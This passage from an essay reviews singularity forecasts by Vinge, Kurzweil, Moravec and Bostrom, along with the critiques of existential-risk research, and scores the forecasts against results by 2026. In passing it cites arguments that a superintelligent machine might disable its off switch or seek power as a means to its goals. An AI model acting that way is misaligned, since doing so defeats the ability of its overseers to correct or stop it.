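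In 1993 his signs of failure had started with hardware. This time he started with software:

1. Programmers never learn to make full use of faster machines, and their biggest projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it.
2. Customers stop wanting better chips, because nobody can exploit them.
3. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though engineers have not reached a physical limit.
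4. Research on new materials stagnates, partly for lack of better computers.

He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, the missing software ends the growth in computing power, which reverses the reasoning of those who expected cheap computing power to produce the software sooner or later.

Vinge then sketched three futures for a world without a singularity. Countries might return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, which could destroy civilisation in an afternoon. There might be a golden age, with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone. Or civilisation might fall and recover again and again. He found this cycle much more plausible than the golden age, and warned that the worst collapse could kill everyone on Earth. His remedy was self-sufficient settlements in space. For that, the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram,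 would have to fall at least tenfold.

Vinge's talk is a fair answer to the charge that he could not imagine being wrong. It also shows that he had reasons to worry about extinction apart from the singularity. He thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might be worse without a singularity, because the weapons and the environmental threats would remain.

### A criticism from inside the institutes

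When Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the study of existential risk, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought research on human extinction was overdue and wanted people to do it better. They objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which in their view had dominated the field since Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003. It combines three views:

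- *Transhumanism*, in the sense that posthumans could have far better lives than ours, so it is worth trying to create them.
- *Total utilitarianism*, which holds that people should maximise the total amount of wellbeing, so that adding happy people is as good as making existing people happier.
- *Strong longtermism*, which holds that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the very distant future.

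Cremer and Kemp offered this as an ideal type and accepted that individual writers depart from it. They argued that few people hold even one of these views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, and 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

Critics conceded that an unpopular view can be correct, but they objected that researchers had built one into the definition of existential risk and were now advising governments that act on behalf of everyone else. Bostrom's definition, for example, puts permanent technological stagnation in the same class as death in a nuclear war.

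Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had tried to avoid the problem in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defined existential risks as threats to humanity's long-term potential, and proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then use a "Long Reflection" to work out what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify threats to something without some idea of what it is. They accepted that people of almost any outlook would want to avoid extinction. Their objection is therefore strongest for outcomes such as permanent stagnation, which some people would hate and others would like.

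They also distrusted sums that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous future. As they report one of Bostrom's examples, there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist, and somebody reduces existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point:

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives

Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so no problem that affects only the living could matter as much as existential risk. Cremer and Kemp compared such reasoning to the thought experiment "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises someone a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for their wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that anyone who only maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet.

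Defenders usually answer that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Cremer and Kemp thought this merely avoids the question of what to do about very unlikely risks. But it is an adequate answer for AI if the probability estimate is any good, and Posner's calculations had already shown that a modest chance of extinction justifies a lot of spending even if future people are given no weight. The criticism weakens the claim that existential risk should take priority over everything else. It weakens the claim that AI deserves serious attention much less, and it doesn't affect the argument that a badly designed superintelligence would be dangerous.

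### Can the research make things worse?

Cremer and Kemp's most worrying charge was that people who study existential risk may increase it. One way is by assuming that nobody can stop a technology. Vinge thought this of the singularity, and Bostrom doubted that any ban on dangerous inventions would hold. Someone who believes a technology is unstoppable will recommend building a safe version first, which may bring the dangerous version closer.

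Cremer and Kemp countered with the example of weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that governments can give up a military technology. But armies lost little by giving up weather modification, while AI is valuable to both armies and companies, so the example doesn't show that a ban on AI would be as easy.

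Fear of extinction can also make extreme measures look reasonable. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what might protect civilisation if a new technology made it very easy to destroy. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes one option, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would help to monitor the recordings, and "freedom officers" could send police or drones to stop a suspect. Cremer and Kemp noted that Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal and promoted it in a popular talk, which makes it harder to defend as a thought experiment. A government with such a system could probably keep itself in power indefinitely, an outcome very similar to one on Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters.

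Part of this criticism is out of date. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous developments, but in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares demanded a worldwide halt. Their willingness to enforce it with military action, however, illustrates the other problem. If a policy cuts the chance of an AI disaster by three percentage points but adds four points of risk from war or tyranny, it is a bad policy even if everything they believe about AI is true. This criticism applies to the remedies rather than to the claim that AI is dangerous, and it gives people who accept that claim an extra reason to be careful.

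### TESCREAL and eugenics

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named a wider group of movements TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They published a journal paper about it in 2024. Cosmism here is the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe, and rationalism is the movement of the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and at first they focused mainly on health and poverty. Gebru and Torres argued that the seven movements share members and ideas, and that they descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children.

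Grba repeats some of Torres's evidence about Bostrom. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' mailing list an email that contained a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. He apologised in 2023, but Grba objects that he did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Grba also points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper mentioned "dysgenic" pressures, a reference to the old eugenicist fear that less intelligent people will have more children. Bostrom listed these pressures as a possible disaster, but he expected other developments to make them irrelevant long before they could have much effect.

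This history matters when a writer's values are part of the argument. Anyone who defines a disaster as the loss of a "desirable" future is asking readers to trust his judgement about which lives and abilities are desirable, and readers may reasonably refuse. But the history has no bearing on whether a machine would disable its off switch, because the soundness of Omohundro's reasoning about that doesn't depend on who accepts it. Similarly, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who was a prominent effective altruist, went to prison for fraud. That is a reason to check a charity's donors, but not to change one's mind about AI.

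Many people who fear advanced AI also reject transhumanism. Joy wanted to give up the technologies that transhumanists were hoping for, and de Garis's imaginary Terrans would go to war to prevent them. Grba discusses *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell worried about machines that pursue fixed objectives too efficiently. People can share that worry without having a view on whether posthumans would be better than humans.

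Grba challenges the claim of danger directly. He sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would, without human input, decide to make domination its ultimate purpose. This objection misses the argument, because Omohundro and Bostrom expected a machine to seek power as a means to whatever purpose it already had. Grba's criticism of the forecast is better. Researchers still have no agreed definition of intelligence, and superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check predictions of it against earlier cases. That should make people doubt confident dates for its arrival and, equally, confident claims that it will never happen.

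### Was safety a disguise?

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In Gleiberman's account, the Extropians of the 1980s and 1990s were libertarians who often disliked the very idea of government, which embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. In 2002 James Hughes, a transhumanist organiser, advised the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists then recast much the same projects as charity. At first they stressed the lives that technology could save. The Singularity Institute asked potential donors in 2002, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Later they stressed the existential risks that technology might cause,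 while still calling for its development.

Gleiberman has good evidence that the same people kept promoting many of the same projects, and Hughes's advice shows that at least one of them thought about presentation. It is harder to show that their concern for safety was a disguise, because people who had sincerely changed their minds would have left a similar record. One test is what they recommend when safety and progress conflict. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted supporters to evade any regulation of AI, but by 2025 he wanted governments to stop its development by force, which is hard to reconcile with promoting it. Gleiberman's description fits Bostrom's early papers better, because Bostrom counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster in itself.

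The critics have a stronger case when they question who sets the priorities. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021, Open Philanthropy, founded by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had given $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. It had also given $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Two donors had great influence over which dangers researchers studied, though these figures don't show that the money was badly spent.

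Grba adds that warnings about AI can serve the companies that build it. Leading companies say that AI could be catastrophic and that others may not build it safely, which leads to the convenient conclusion that governments should license only a few firms with strong internal controls. A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it affects how much weight to give the company's word. A large company loses very little by calling for licences that smaller rivals can't obtain, so the call is weak evidence that the company is really afraid. Stopping its most profitable work would be much stronger evidence.

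## How the forecasts compare with what happened by 2026

When Lanier and Nordmann attacked the forecasts, nobody could yet check most of them. By December 2026 many of the dates have passed and others are close. The forecasters did well on hardware and badly on robots. Some were roughly right about when AI software would advance, but they did not foresee the method.

| Area | Forecast | Date given | Result by December 2026 |
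|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Bostrom: the fastest supercomputer reaches 10¹⁴ ops | 2004 to 2008 | Right (2005) |
| Hardware | Bostrom: it reaches 10¹⁷ ops | 2015 to 2024 | Right (2018) |
| Hardware | Moravec: $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ ops | 2020s | About right |
| Hardware | Kurzweil: $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ ops | 2020 to 2023 | Late |
| Software | Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1978, later "by 2000" | Wrong |
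| Software | Bostrom: enough neuroscience to copy the brain's principles | About 2012 | Wrong, but AI advanced without it |
| Software | Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Missed, though his outer limit is 2030 |
| Software | Kurzweil: effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| Software | Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open |
| Robots | Moravec: general-purpose robots | 2010 | Wrong |
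| Robots | Moravec: robots with human intelligence | 2040 | Open |
| Social | Kurzweil: 105 statements about life and technology | 2019 | About a quarter right |
| Social | Von Foerster: world population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Wrong |

(There were a little over eight billion people on the day.)

### Supercomputers

TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks them by how quickly they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. On this measure, Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower figure in 2005. IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ two years later. All three results fell within the periods he gave in 1998. Summit also met the forecast he made in 2000 that hardware would reach 10¹⁷ before 2019.

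In June 2026 TOP500 (2026) ranked LineShine, a Chinese machine, as the fastest supercomputer, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The top speed had doubled about every 17 months since December 1997, Bostrom's starting point, which is within his range of 12 to 18 months. But the doubling time has lengthened, from about 13 months before October 2005 to an average of 19 months since.

Bostrom first described Moore's law as a law about processor speed. In his postscript of August 2000, he noticed that Blue Gene would get its power from many processors rather than much faster ones, and suggested measuring computing power per dollar instead. Single processors almost stopped getting faster in the mid-2000s, so a forecast based on their speed would have failed.

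The Top500 list of supercomputers has since become a poor guide to the computing available for AI. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that the top ten did not change between June and November 2026 and only 27 new machines joined the list, the fewest since it began in 1993. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, AI companies are taking the chips. The largest known AI data centres together have the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²² operations a second, or 160,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate for one brain.

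Supercomputers reached Bostrom's highest estimate of the brain's speed in 2018. Human-level AI didn't arrive with them, and he had warned that it might not. But the language models that changed the field appeared within about five years of that date, so his upper estimate was a fair guide to when ambitious attempts would become practical.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s. Whether this forecast has come true depends on how many bits each operation handles. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, and that figure assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic.

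The card's list price is about $1,025 in 1998 dollars, so Moravec's forecast was almost exactly right at 32 bits, although the card needs a computer around it and shops often charged more than the list price. The 32-bit comparison is reasonable because he had counted instructions on ordinary computers.

Kurzweil predicted a hundred times more, 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 by 2023 at the latest. In 2005 dollars, the same card falls short by a factor of about 120 at 32-bit precision and about 4 at 4-bit precision. The 4-bit comparison is probably fairer, because he counted each signal between neurons as one calculation and those signals are not very precise. Even at 4 bits, his forecast was several years too early.

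His previous forecast fell further short. In 1999 he expected a computer costing $4,000, or about $6,000 in 2019 dollars, to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a personal blog post, compared this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and managed 1.1 × 10¹³. The post put the gap at about a thousandfold, but its own figures give a factor of about 1,800. Choosing an Apple desktop makes the forecast look worse, since graphics cards of the time offered much more speed for the money, but they would not have closed the gap.

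Kurzweil did not think he had fallen behind. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His evidence was that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his 2005 book came out, after adjusting for inflation. That is an enormous improvement, but one can compare it with the curve he published in 2005:

- The curve predicts growth by a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023, or a doubling every 12 months.
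- Growth by a factor of 11,200 over the same 18 years means a doubling every 16 months.

The price of computing fell exponentially, as Kurzweil said it would, but the fall did not speed up. On his curve, the doubling time was already down to 14 months in 2000 and should have kept shrinking. His own figure does not show this second level of growth, which distinguished his law from ordinary exponential growth.

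This makes a large difference by 2045. If prices in 2005 were on his curve and computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy about 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second in 2045, instead of 2.4 × 10²⁴. If spending is a trillion dollars a year, as he assumed, one year's new computers would have about 500 times the power of all human brains, instead of 24 million times. They would not reach a billion times, the factor he originally asked for, until about 2073. Higher spending would bring that date forward, but it would take an enormous increase to make up the difference.

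Kurzweil was right that growth in computing would continue even as transistors became harder to shrink, but he was mostly wrong about how. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over by 2019, and they did not. Computing prices kept falling partly because engineers put thousands of simple processors on one chip and then reduced the precision of the arithmetic, which neural networks tolerate well.

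### AI without a theory of the brain

Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. On any ordinary reading he missed, though someone could argue that the AI companies of 2023 already had the means and needed only more computers. His outer limit of 2030 is still four years away.

Neuroscience did not provide the decisive help that Bostrom and Kurzweil expected. Engineers instead trained large artificial networks on huge collections of text and other data. In 1998, Bostrom had doubted that such training would work for large networks. He had also pointed out that somebody has to supply the right answer for every output, which he thought would be possible only for a few specialised tasks.

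Faster computers made it practical to train large networks, and training them to predict the next word of a text meant that nobody had to supply the answers, because the text already contains them. His objection was sensible, but it held only if nobody found a task that was both easy to mark and broad enough to teach a machine a great deal.

Kurzweil now attributes AI's "startling breakthroughs" to new algorithms and big data. This is a fair description, but in 2005 he described a route to human-level AI through brain scans. If a machine does reach that level by 2029, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about how it would happen.

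Moravec's forecast was more accurate. He expected researchers to find the programs once they had enough computing power, and that is roughly what happened with language, though new ideas about how to build networks also mattered.

### Moravec's robots

It did not happen with robots, which were Moravec's own subject. In his book *Robot*, he expected a new generation every ten years:

| Date | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
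|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,000 MIPS | Lizard | Moving around and handling objects in ordinary surroundings |
| 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| 2030 | 3 million MIPS | Monkey | Planning by simulating the world |
| 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

In 2004 Moravec reported that Seegrid, which makes vehicles that steer themselves by sight, was using about 1,000 MIPS, the brainpower of a guppy. That made a robot with the brainpower of a lizard plausible by 2010. But the forecast was for a "universal" robot, able to do many different chores by running different programs, and the robots that sold well each did one job. As of 2026, robots vacuum floors, move goods around warehouses and drive paying passengers through several cities, but none on sale can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

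The abilities have arrived in almost the reverse of the order Moravec forecast. AI systems can work through problems in mathematics and law, which he expected of the 2040 generation of robots, while robots still struggle to handle objects as he expected them to in 2010. He might have predicted this, since he had pointed out in the 1980s that it is easier to give computers an adult's reasoning than a one-year-old's perception and movement.

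In 2010, a lack of computing power could have explained the delay in robotics, but a car can now carry a card that runs at 100 million MIPS, Moravec's estimate for matching the human brain. A more likely explanation is a shortage of data, because people have written an enormous amount of text but recorded comparatively little about how hands move and what they feel. Moravec's theory that computing power sets the pace of progress fits language fairly well but fits robotics, his own field, poorly.

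### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for other people to grade. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute took 172 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" as the midpoint. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results for nine volunteers Armstrong recruited himself and for a separate group from Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 Armstrong did this again with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot reported the percentages.

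| Predictions for | Graded by | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 102 of 108 (94%) as correct. In another count he got 127 of 147 (86%). Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

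Some of the gap may come from how people divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The graders counted this as two predictions, and marked the bold first one false and the trivial second one true. If four statements depend on the same mistaken assumption, one person can count four errors and another can count one. Vague wording also allows an author to grade his own predictions more generously than a stranger would. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 42% and 94%.

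It is harder to judge whether 42% is good, because nobody knows how well an informed person would have done in 1999. Random guesses would have done much worse, since many of the predictions were quite specific. He looks respectable compared with other well-known futurists. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and found the forecasts of John Naisbitt, who wrote about social trends, too vague to score. But Luu used his own method, so his percentages are not directly comparable with Armstrong's.

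Kurzweil's worst mistakes about 2019 concerned virtual reality. He expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes, so realistic that a caller might seem to be in the room, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. He did much better on privacy, predicting that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost every move they made. He also expected most meetings and most teaching to take place at a distance. This was false in 2019 and became true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic rather than improved technology.

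One reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was generally more accurate about software. Speech recognition and automatic translation, for instance, became good enough for ordinary conversation only shortly before 2019, and few people in 1999 would have expected this, given the programs of the time. Kurzweil also said that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, would both be in wide use, and he was right about the networks.

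His defenders sometimes say that he gets the facts right but the dates about ten years too early. Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. His predictions for 2019 should look good in 2029 if his defenders are right, but only in 2039 if everything takes twice as long, so grading them again in 2029 would help to decide between the two views.

### Always twenty years away

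Kurzweil's mixed record is better than that of most people who have predicted human-level AI. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive. The predicted dates contradicted one another, and experts' predictions looked much like other people's. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead, and this was also true of the forecasts that had already failed.

Several forecasts in this history fit the pattern. Good looked 20 years ahead in 1959 and 16 in 1962, and Kurzweil looked 24 years ahead in 2005. Such a distance is convenient because it is near enough to interest people and far enough that few will remember to check. But it can also be an honest guess by someone who thinks the problem needs a generation of work. The pattern is evidence that forecasters have little information on which to base a date. It doesn't show that the next forecast will be wrong,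 because if human-level AI ever arrives, somebody will have predicted it 20 years earlier.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished predictions of a date from plans, which are claims only that a project would succeed if somebody carried it out. Moravec made such a plan in the 1970s. He thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer of 10¹² ops, his estimate for the brain at the time, in about ten years. Nobody made the effort, so his claim was never tested. By the end of the decade he expected such a machine in about 20 years if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. An American weapons laboratory had a machine of that speed in 1997, but by then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold.

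In a later paper, Armstrong noted that published views still ranged from AI being impossible to AI being imminent. He thought it was important to learn how reliable such predictions are, because warnings that AI could be extremely dangerous are also predictions.

### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is unusual because its terms say exactly what would count. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published these rules:

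- Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in each trial, and a session has at least three trials.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

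A committee of three chooses the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor each supply one member, and those two choose the third. If no computer passes both tests in an official session by the end of 2029, Kapor wins.

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran an easier version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Students and paid online volunteers played 1,023 games.

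| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with basic instructions | 21% |

The character was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, usually answered in fewer than five words and didn't pretend to know much.

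This result meets, about 25 years late, a forecast that Turing made in 1950. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 27% of games when it played the character and 64% when it did not.

This result would not win Kurzweil his bet. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. No committee chose the interrogators. They mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Posing as a teenager who says little can work well for four minutes, but a judge with two hours can ask for a long story or an argument. The bet's rules let candidates invent a life history, so a computer could still try the same persona.

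A score of 73% is also a little suspicious, because interrogators who couldn't tell a person from a machine would choose the machine as the human half the time. These interrogators evidently saw a difference but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. With experience, judges could learn to draw the right one. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine beating people at seeming human is a sign of a badly designed test.

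The machine's chance of fooling at least two of the three judges depends heavily on how good the judges are. If it fooled each judge in 73% of two-hour sessions, it would pass that part of the test in 82% of trials. If it fooled each judge only 10% of the time, it would pass in about 3%.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models can pass as human in stricter tests. Rahimov and colleagues found that an ordinary language model passed a short test with one chat window but failed a stricter one, in which people compared it with a real person and earned a bonus for a correct answer. They also cite an experiment with no time limit, in which people recognised the older GPT-4 Turbo as a machine 97% of the time. But UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models could still pass when Jones and Bergen repeated their study with 15-minute conversations. *Cultural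 Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to help the judges. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed the Turing test, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). That year he rejected such a claim about Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that pretended to be a 13-year-old boy. If he thinks current models are good enough to pass, he can call for an official session before 2029, but he would have to find the money for it.

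### Dates people give now

In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked whether a machine would win the bet for Kurzweil. In October 2025 the forecasters gave it an 85% chance. For a similar question about a long test with informed judges who try to expose the machine, their median date was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median implies a chance of not much more than half by the end of 2029. Either the forecasters thought the bet's rules were easier, or at least one of the two forecasts is inaccurate.

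The site also gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Its users choose which questions to answer, and many follow AI closely, so they may expect faster progress than other informed people do. Passing for human in conversation is also a much narrower achievement than doing all of a person's work, as the robots show.

Kurzweil's forecasts have hardly changed. According to his publisher's summary, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s. He still expects the singularity in 2045, but that date now depends on using nanotechnology to connect people's brains to computers. Progress in language models is very little help in predicting when that will be possible, because the connection depends on medicine and molecular-scale engineering. Biology was one of the areas where Armstrong's reader thought Kurzweil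 had expected too much change.
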